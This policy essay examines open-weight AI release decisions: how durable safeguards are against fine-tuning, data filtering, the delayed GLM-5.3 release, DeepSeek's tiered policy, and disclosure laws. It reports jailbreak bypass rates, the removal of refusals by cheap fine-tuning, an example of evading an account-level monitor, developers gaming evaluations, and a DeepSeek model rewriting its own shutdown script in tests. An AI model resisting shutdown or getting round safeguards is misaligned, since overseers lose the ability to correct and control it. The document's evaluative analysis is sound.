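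A more serious objection is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose a test has a margin of error of three points, and each new open-weight model scores two points higher than the last. No single release is measurably more dangerous than its predecessor, but after ten releases the score has risen by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues report margins of several points on some of their tests. Because of this cumulative effect, they say developers should also consider absolute risk.

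The baseline has also moved quickly. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues thought that the best models were still well below expert hackers. By April 2026, Anthropic's hosted Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models now lag by 4 to 7 months in this field, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A model that is too dangerous to release by this standard may become acceptable once a less careful rival publishes something similar.

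Marginal risk is still a reasonable test for a single release, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already on thousands of computers. But someone also needs to set a ceiling on the total risk from the whole series of releases. Kapoor and colleagues never offered the framework as a complete rule for release decisions. It doesn't weigh the benefits of a release, and it can't cover threats that nobody has thought of. Developers may not even be making the basic comparison, since Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't systematically measure models against existing ones.

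### How long do safeguards last?

Tests of the shipped model would be more informative if its safeguards could survive hostile training. Researchers usually measure survival by the number of fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples.

Tamirisa et al. (2025) reported a method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* whose safeguards attackers could not remove even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined defences of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that durability is extremely hard to test. They warn that such tests can easily mislead people into thinking that safeguards last longer than they do.

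A defence can hold against one set of attacks and fail against another that differs only in its details. Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap. Inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other teams attack the same defences, even the best last only several hundred training steps, and ordinary ones fail within dozens. A developer's claim that its safeguards are "tamper-resistant" therefore means little unless it specifies the attacks, which another team should preferably have carried out. Many developers make no such claim. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) records no tamper-resistant safeguards in the released weights of GLM-4.6 or the Qwen3 family.

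The best published results come from removing dangerous material before the model learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about potentially dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A more selective version, which used a second program to check the flagged documents, added less than 1% to the computation required. UK AISI's high ranking of data filtering is based on this research.

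The filtered models scored much worse on the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge, with no visible loss of ability in unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on the kind of biology the filter had removed. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text also failed to restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid a defence added after training.

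These are strong results for a small model, but filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and supplied a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well on these because they could still read, even though they had never learned the facts. An additional defence reduced this ability, but nothing the team tried withstood further training combined with supplied passages. A filtered model connected to a search engine may therefore be more dangerous than its score without passages suggests, although, as O'Brien and colleagues note, a person could use the same search engine directly.

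The 10,000 steps also took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which a determined attacker could rent. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether any resistance achievable today is a meaningful barrier, or whether having to find suitable training data would slow attackers down.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that reduction. The two findings may not conflict, because halving the material on a subject is a much weaker step than removing nearly all of it. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of filtering matter a great deal, and complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a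 new model's filter is closer to OpenAI's or to the one that worked.

### Does careful testing count against the developer?

Worst-case testing gives developers an incentive to test less thoroughly. Each test gives only a lower bound on the danger, so additional effort can raise the measured danger but can't lower it. Suppose that a developer will withhold any model that scores above 60 on a danger test, and that a skilled attacker could get its model to 70. A week of light testing might find 45, and three months of hostile fine-tuning might find 65. After the light testing, the developer would release the model believing it was below the threshold, whereas after the fine-tuning it would have the best available evidence against its own release. If it published that evidence, critics and regulators could quote it.

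The problem is worse for open weights, because the developer has fewer ways to respond to a bad result. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and still launched it. O'Brien and colleagues write that Anthropic switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons. Both companies could rely on safeguards that stayed on their own servers. An open-weight developer with the same finding would have to retrain the model, delay it or keep it closed.

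Developers' disclosures are consistent with this account. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four requirements for testing open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* had earlier found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed, and Meta generally gave no numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. Casper and colleagues worry that, without common tests, developers can game evaluations with superficial safeguards that look good on the model as released.

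But these findings do not show why developers test so little. Worst-case testing is expensive, and few companies can spend as much as the attacker in OpenAI's study. Fewer still have biologists available to write the questions. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that the burden of an evaluation should depend partly on the developer's capacity and release strategy, and suggests starting with cheap tests that may rule out elevated risk. A small laboratory that runs only cheap tests may be short of money and staff rather than hiding something. Some developers may not believe that their models are dangerous.

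The two fullest examples also seem to contradict the claim. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both tried to make their own models dangerous, published their conclusions and released the weights. Trying hard to make a model dangerous and failing is a much better argument for release than showing that it refused testers' questions. A developer that expects a good result therefore has a reason to test thoroughly and disclose that it did.

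Two favourable examples are weak evidence, however, because a developer with a bad result may publish neither the weights nor the test. The incentive is also likely to be strongest in cases unlike these two, when a model is near the threshold and its developer badly wants to release it. Wallace and colleagues think even small open-weight models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace, which would put more developers in that position.

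Anyone can test the weights after release and embarrass a developer that overlooked something, so a company with a reputation to protect has some reason to look for problems before release. This does much less to protect the public, because the weights are already public by the time outsiders find a problem.

The incentive problem is therefore real, but the evidence does not show how much of today's limited testing it explains. The problem would shrink if every developer of a capable open-weight model had to run the same adversarial tests, with the passing score set in advance and someone other than the developer checking how much effort went into them. Careful developers would then no longer be at a disadvantage for testing more thoroughly than their rivals.

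## When has a dangerous-capability finding delayed or blocked an open release?

The clearest recent case is GLM-5.3. In August 2026 its developer, Z.ai, judged the model so good at hacking that it held back the weights for about two weeks before publishing them. Outsiders would find a permanent block harder to spot, because a company that cancels a release doesn't have to announce it or explain what its tests found. Z.ai and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, have since endorsed rules for deciding when a dangerous capability should stop a release.

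### Two weeks in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights so that it could test and strengthen its safeguards, and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners. KrASIA reported that Z.ai would at first reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for partners and verified users.

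According to the announcement, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws in real software, and 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives a CyberGym score of 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 more than doubled the score of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better among the models Z.ai tested.

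A high CyberGym score does not show that a model will discover many new flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that the benchmark's creators reported 759 crashes, but manual checking confirmed only nine as previously unknown flaws. Z.ai had more direct evidence from real software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company counted 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity and some about 40 years old. Its partners included two universities and the security teams of several Chinese companies, among them Tencent. GLM-5.3 scored lower than Western models on some other security and coding benchmarks.

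Z.ai therefore disclosed a good deal about the danger before the weights came out, but much less about how it would decide whether to release them. Press accounts of the launch mention no score or finding that would have delayed the weights further, and no results from partners who tried to break the safeguards. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, give no such criterion in their framework either. They write only that the company published the full weights once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before the tests had finished, which suggests that it expected the model to pass.

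Z.ai lists three safeguards in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026): systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training that teaches the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release, so two weeks spent on the other two safeguards would have done little to make the download safer.

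The delay could still help by giving software makers time to fix the flaws the model had found, though two weeks is a short time for that. Anthropic gave defenders a longer head start with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to a limited group. Those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But Anthropic could keep its restrictions for as long as it liked, whereas Z.ai's were always going to end with the release.

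Z.ai delayed the open release of its 320-billion-parameter model for two weeks, citing safety, and then published it under the MIT licence, which puts very few limits on use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release before. Concordia works closely with Z.ai, but the point is fair. When a developer gives safety as its reason for a delay, other developers and governments at least learn that it found something worrying.

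### What testers found after the release

In an assessment published on 17 September, roughly three weeks after the weights became public, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview.

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit, meaning a working attack from start to finish, in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) relays the results of a second test, with 100 tasks, in which the models had to take full control of how a program runs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

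Anthropic's figure of 50 out of 410, or about 12%, almost certainly measures something different from the 54.4% that Z.ai had announced for the same benchmark. ExploitBench divides the work of building an attack into milestones, and NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, reports how many tasks a model completes up to each one. A score based on milestones gives credit for partial progress, whereas Anthropic's figure counts only finished attacks.

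Suppose a benchmark has ten flaws with five milestones each, and a model reaches the first two milestones on nine flaws and all five on the tenth. It has reached 23 of 50 milestones (46%) but built a complete exploit for only one of the ten flaws (10%). The milestone score is more useful for tracking improvement across a series of models. The exploit score is closer to what an attacker with little skill could get from the model unaided, but it understates how much the model would help a skilled attacker, who might be able to complete an exploit from an intermediate milestone.

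GLM-5.3 came just behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview on both measures. CAISI had earlier given Mythos Preview a milestone score of 57.2%, but Z.ai may have used different tools and time limits in its own test.

Fasano and colleagues were more critical of the safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison favors hosted models like Claude, because Anthropic can screen requests on its own servers. A determined attacker would remove GLM-5.3's refusals altogether anyway. Vonk estimates this would cost about $1,200, which is trivial for a criminal group.

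An Anthropic researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a local copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is probably the most worrying result, because it did not depend on a benchmark of known flaws.

Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it could benefit from a report that an open rival is dangerous. But others have reached similar conclusions about the model's abilities. Japan's AI safety institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once.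 AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. The 64% to 100% bypass rate comes from Anthropic alone and should carry less weight until someone else repeats the finding.

Outsiders could check GLM-5.3 this thoroughly partly because they had the weights, so open release helped produce better safety information. That information came too late to affect the release, but Z.ai could have commissioned the same tests during the two weeks and published the results before deciding whether to release the weights.

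### Did the release help defenders?

Z.ai argued for publishing the weights, saying that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needs an open shield. Attackers can already look for flaws in widely used software. If only a few companies have models that find flaws quickly, everyone else must wait for those companies to help. Z.ai offered to scan the code of open-source projects, many of which have no money for a security team.

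After a recent breach involving OpenAI's models, Hugging Face told Axios that it had investigated with GLM-5.2 because the guardrails on leading US models had blocked its requests. A filter that cannot distinguish an investigator from an intruder will sometimes stop the investigator, a problem that open weights avoid. Fasano and colleagues themselves accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems.

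Withholding such models can help even if the delay is temporary, because defenders can use a few months to fix flaws that they could not fix in two weeks. Some people think withholding them is futile because it only buys time. An article in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run one on a desktop computer, and should put their effort into better security instead of export bans and guardrails. Better security is worth having whether or not developers withhold their models.

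Supporters of open models also have reasons unrelated, or only loosely related, to hacking. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), thinks the clearest reason is to prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. Nvidia, which argues for open models, sells the chips they run on, so both sides have commercial interests.

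There is little evidence of actual harm so far. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert took this to weaken the case for banning open models, but was less sure by the end of the month, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert described the wave as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise.

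Neither observation is strong evidence about GLM-5.3 in particular. A surge in disclosed flaws can mean defenders are finding them first, and hosted models may have found many of them. The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence because misuse of a downloaded model is hard to trace.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy includes some of the decision rules that the GLM-5.3 release lacked. The company published a 12-page summary of the policy on 3 December 2026. A year earlier, when DeepSeek released its V3.2 model, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company did not appear to have run any safety tests beforehand.

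The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (persuading or deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control (people no longer being able to reliably steer, change or shut down a model). ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek must approve a model separately for its hosted service and for open release. A model can therefore be approved for one and not the other.

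*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) is the fullest press account. DeepSeek's testers first establish what a model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the safeguards available for that form of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They place the model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk by comparing it with other companies' models.

| Tier | Ability in one area of risk | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
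|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, mitigations, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which the company records internally, and committee approval |

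The red-line analysis is the part of the process that does not depend on comparison with other models, because a red line is an outcome that the developer treats as unacceptable whatever other models can do. At L2, DeepSeek must also prioritise mitigations that still work after release, which favours changes to the model over filters on a server.

Having separate tiers for each kind of risk is sensible because a model could be unremarkable on general benchmarks and still be among the best at hacking. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that a model's overall ranking does not determine whether its weights can be released.

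DeepSeek must test every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service. It commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro model, and the results came out in November. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of Concordia's tests without the provider's guardrails, and in 12% with them. An assessment of the hosted version alone would have understated how often a downloaded model does this by more than a factor of three.

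DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, lists a chair and two vice-chairs and says the committee can invite outside experts. The members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek separates the staff who evaluate a model from those who manage its release, which should make it harder for a launch date to influence a test result. But the committee that makes the final decision includes product staff, and the company chooses all its members.

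According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and can pause it, substitute a different version or remove the dangerous ability.

### What DeepSeek has to publish

Every DeepSeek release must come with a model card, and some will also have a technical report. The card must include the model's architecture and size, its licence, its intended uses and known limits, and a description of the training data. It must also confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the areas of risk covered, summarise the test results (including those of outside evaluators) and explain why DeepSeek decided to release the model.

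DeepSeek disclosed more than many open-weight developers have. A reader could learn from the disclosure that the company had tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons, roughly what the tests found, and why it thought the release was acceptable.

DeepSeek can keep the details of its safety margin private. According to ChinaTechNews, it does not commit to publishing the full analysis for its most capable models, and it relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits. Its staff must record five things about each risk: its severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty of the estimate, how much the release adds to it, and how much it contributes to the total over time. The model card does not have to include any of these, although a summary of the results might include some.

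Outsiders therefore have the least information when the stakes are highest. Suppose DeepSeek releases an L3 model and writes in the card that its analysis found an adequate margin. That statement could be true whether the margin was wide or just enough to persuade a divided committee. If the card included a numerical limit and a score, readers could see the distance between them and object if the company later moved the limit.

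DeepSeek has a reason to keep part of the analysis private, since an account of what a model lacks could help an attacker decide how to fine-tune it. This reason applies less strongly to how large the experts thought the margin was, how much they disagreed, or how long the testers tried to make the model dangerous.

The policy is also voluntary and only days old. 刘 notes that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. How DeepSeek handles the first L3 model it wants to release will be better evidence of its commitment than the policy's text.

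### Why the danger threshold is lower for open weights

DeepSeek classifies models mainly by comparing them with other models. Concordia AI and Z.ai's November 2026 framework focuses more on how much risk society can bear. Under that framework, open-weight models need a lower danger threshold.

The first three considerations determine how much danger a release creates. A developer largely controls the conditions in which a hosted model runs, but people can use a downloaded model anywhere, with or without safeguards. More kinds of people can also misuse a downloaded model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who rely on ready-made tricks, skilled developers with one powerful machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and well-resourced groups comparable to the original developer. An open release reaches all of them at once, while a hosted service can exclude some.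 The third is the model's ability, which testers should measure by what the best-equipped of these groups could get out of it.

The fourth is how well society can withstand the harm. If banks and hospitals patch their software quickly, a model that writes attack code does less damage. The threshold is the point where the danger exceeds what society can absorb, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable after defences improve. Tse and colleagues suggest that open-weight thresholds could rise over time if the open-source community becomes good at spotting threats.

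This argument is persuasive about the direction of the adjustment but does not settle its size. The framework recommends an overall judgment and has no formula for combining the four considerations, so two honest developers could agree with every step and still draw the line in quite different places.

Once a developer has estimated the risk that remains after its safeguards, it puts the model in one of three zones:

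- Green means that the risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has stripped of refusals or trained to do harm. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and keep watching for problems.
- Yellow means that the risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and the hosting platforms. The developer can release the model in stages, give access to approved researchers, or offer it as a hosted service while it considers whether to publish the weights.
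- Red means that the model has crossed a red line. The developer suspends or postpones the release and assesses the model again.

If a developer discovers only after release that a model belongs in the red zone, others, such as platforms and cybersecurity defenders, have to respond.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing the right form of release, but they do not say which zone it was in. The two-week delay seems to fit the yellow zone and the final release the green zone, though it is not obvious what changed in between. The model did not become worse at hacking, and improved refusals would not count for much, because a green model must be acceptable without them. By the framework's reasoning, society's resilience is the main thing that could have improved in two weeks, because partners found flaws and software makers fixed them. Z.ai may instead have judged that the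 model was green all along and delayed it as a precaution. If so, it disagreed with Fasano and colleagues, who thought the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do.

The framework and DeepSeek's policy also differ on loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it out because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, while DeepSeek tests for it. Concordia's own shutdown result is some evidence for DeepSeek's choice, since the unwanted behaviour was much more common without filters, and people who download the model would not have those filters. One test of one behaviour does not show that open release makes a real loss of control more likely, but it is a reason to include the risk in the assessment.

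Meta, long the best-known Western developer of open-weight models, took a different approach in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. Meta described particular catastrophes, such as a devastating cyberattack, and assessed whether a model would help someone cause one. It would not release a model that provided significant help, and would stop developing one that would uniquely enable the catastrophe. An advantage of this approach is that a model is not considered less dangerous just because a rival scores higher on a benchmark. But the word "uniquely" partly undoes this advantage, because a model is no longer unique once a similar one is available. Meta's current document is the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, which Tse and colleagues cite when they write that developers themselves acknowledge that methods for monitoring published weights are still poor.

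### The ratchet objection

DeepSeek's tiers share a weakness with marginal-risk assessment. Each release raises the baseline, so many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The baseline never comes down, which is why it is compared to a ratchet.

Real ExploitBench scores illustrate how this could work. GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June 2026, scored 21.4% in CAISI's tests. Kimi K3, from another Chinese developer, then scored 32%, and in August Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The testers differed, and a single benchmark would not decide a model's tier.

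If DeepSeek had had an unreleased model in June that scored 30%, the model would have been L2, because it scored above the best open model and below the best closed ones. DeepSeek would have needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. Once Kimi K3 was available to download, the same model would have been L1 and would have needed neither. A second model that scored 50% would have been L2 until the end of August and L1 from then on, because Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. These releases by other developers would in effect have relaxed DeepSeek's rule for both models, although neither model had changed and DeepSeek had not yet written the rule.

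The line between L2 and L3 also moves, because the best closed models keep improving. If the 4-to-7-month gap that AISI measured on cyber tasks persists, a level of hacking skill will count as L3 when closed models first reach it, as L2 within months, and as L1 once someone has published a model that good. The strictest rule would then apply to each level for only part of a year.

DeepSeek has two protections against this. It records each release's contribution to the cumulative risk, and it compares L2 and L3 models with red lines that do not move when rivals release something. The red lines might be enough if DeepSeek were the only developer, because the first model to approach one would always be L2 or L3 and would get the full analysis. But if a developer with no such policy first publishes a model that crosses DeepSeek's red line for biology, DeepSeek's next model could be nearly as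 dangerous and still be L1. Recording the cumulative risk does not solve this unless DeepSeek also decides how much is too much. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the trend has changed where the threshold should be, but they do not set a limit on the total.

The usual defence of such comparisons is that withholding a model protects almost nobody once a better one is public. This is right when the new model is worse for the attacker's purposes, but it may not be if the new model is smaller. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, and few people own hardware that can run it. A model with slightly less hacking skill that ran on a good laptop would be L1 and could still give many more people the ability to hack.

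More capable models also do not necessarily cause more harm. Each model that finds software flaws helps to fix some of them, so defences against cyberattacks can improve along with the models. If defences keep pace, the total risk could stay level through many releases. This is less likely in biology, where defences improve more slowly, so a series of small increases in capability would be more dangerous there than in hacking.

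A developer could weaken the ratchet while still comparing its models with others. It could apply the red-line analysis to L1 models whenever their absolute ability is high, or compare each candidate with the best open model of a fixed date as well as with today's. A model that was only slightly better than its latest rival but far better than the fixed reference would then get a fuller review. A developer that adopted such a rule might have to hold back a model while rivals' equally dangerous ones remained available. One company has little reason to accept that alone, and the public would gain little if it did, so a fixed limit would work much better if it applied to every developer.

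## What may developers leave out, and are the reasons good?

Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union let developers leave out trade secrets and details that would weaken security. These are good reasons to hide how a developer made a model, but poor ones for hiding what it can do once anyone can download it and find out.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it applies to frontier developers, those that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the safety duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

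A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it uses outside evaluators. By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report, or a model card with the same information. The report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A smaller frontier developer need only publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A company with $400 million in revenue counts as smaller, so it could release the weights of a frontier model without publishing any risk assessment.

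SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it. The framework it requires has to address security only for "unreleased" weights, presumably because a developer cannot secure weights it has released.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits what the reports cover. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Helping a human hacker who stays in charge seems to fall outside this definition, although that is the main worry about GLM-5.3.

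The definition is also stricter in that a developer can disregard information available in similar form from a textbook or website, but not information available only from another company's model. A developer therefore can't leave a risk out of its report just because a rival has already released something equally dangerous, as it might in a marginal-risk assessment.

Developers may redact what they must to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe in the published version what kind of information is missing and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Nobody has to approve a redaction in advance, but the state attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, as Plural's *SB 53* (2025) records. Investigators could then compare the published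 and full versions.

A developer can also hold information back without redacting anything, because SB 53 asks only for summaries of risk assessments. The developer must describe and justify any redactions, but not what it leaves out when writing the summary. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

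### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the original article, as the bill text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. The new version is much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a transparency report similar to California's, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a model and can include in a model card.

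The permitted grounds for redaction are also the same. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that developers must keep records and, where possible, describe and justify redactions.

These rules are untested because the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit. Large developers must register with the state's Department of Financial Services by the effective date.

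### The EU's rules and their open-source exemption

Under the EU's AI Act, most safety information goes to regulators. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation, including information about training and testing, and give it to the EU AI Office on request. The developer must also give other companies the information they need to build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Officials who receive trade secrets must keep them confidential.

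The public training summary reveals little about safety. The European Commission's template covers the main collections of data and the most heavily used web domains. A developer does not have to list individual documents or say which dangerous ones it removed.

Article 53 exempts developers of some open-source models from the duties to write technical documentation and to inform companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or restrict use based on the number of users. GLM-5.3's MIT licence would qualify, but Meta's Llama licences would not, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. Exempt developers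 must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

This exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk when its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

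The EU's Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a full report on each model's risks and may redact only what national security law requires. They also publish a summary if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards, and the Code does not require them to mark or explain each removal. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

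| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety information for the public | Framework and summary of risk assessments | Framework and summary of risk assessments | Summary of the risk report, from companies that signed the Code |
| Grounds for leaving things out | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Commercial sensitivity, effectiveness of safeguards |
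| Must the developer explain redactions to the public? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, where possible | No |
| Exemption for open weights | None | None | From some documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk |

A capable open-weight model may fall outside the main safety duties of all three regimes because those duties depend on how much computing was used to train it. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens, counting only the parameters used for each token. A hypothetical model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half the EU threshold and a twentieth of California's. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend changing the definition.

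### Trade secrets and security after a release

A trade secret is valuable because competitors do not know it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act does not protect information that others can readily discover by proper means, and it treats reverse engineering as proper. A company that publishes its weights therefore loses trade secret protection for whatever an engineer can readily learn from them, including the model's structure and its score on any available test.

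The training data, the method and the failed experiments stay secret. Researchers can sometimes make a model repeat passages from its training text, but they cannot reconstruct the full data and method that way. These secrets may matter even more to an open-weight developer than to a closed one, because competitors can already download the open-weight developer's model.

Trade secrecy is a fair reason to redact a training recipe, but a weak reason to redact a danger score that a rival could get by running the test. OpenAI roughly followed this distinction in its gpt-oss study, publishing the results but describing its hostile training only in general terms. The same reasoning applies to data filtering. A rival might benefit from the filter itself, but would learn little from knowing that it removed 8% of the documents.

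Cybersecurity is a better reason for secrecy about a hosted model than about an open-weight one. Suppose a service sends every tenth conversation to a second, slower monitor and closes an account after three alerts. An attacker who knew this could spread requests over many accounts. The same information wouldn't help someone who runs the model on their own computer, because they have no monitor to evade.

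Many open-weight developers also sell a hosted version of their model and can legitimately leave out details to protect it. They also have to secure their unreleased models, including any copies they deliberately made dangerous for testing. But a safety report should make clear which safeguards a downloader will not get. If a developer writes in a model card that "our systems block 98% of risky requests" and redacts the details for security, a hospital that downloads the model may wrongly assume that the 98% applies to its own copy.

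### Public safety and national security after a release

Public safety is the only reason for withholding information that becomes stronger when the weights are public. The developer cannot patch downloaded copies, so instructions for eliciting a dangerous ability may have to stay redacted for as long as those copies exist.

If a passage in a safety disclosure is too dangerous to publish because readers could apply it to the weights, then the weights are dangerous too, and someone may work out what the passage says. SB 53 lets the developer redact the passage and still release the weights, without explaining how the two decisions are consistent.

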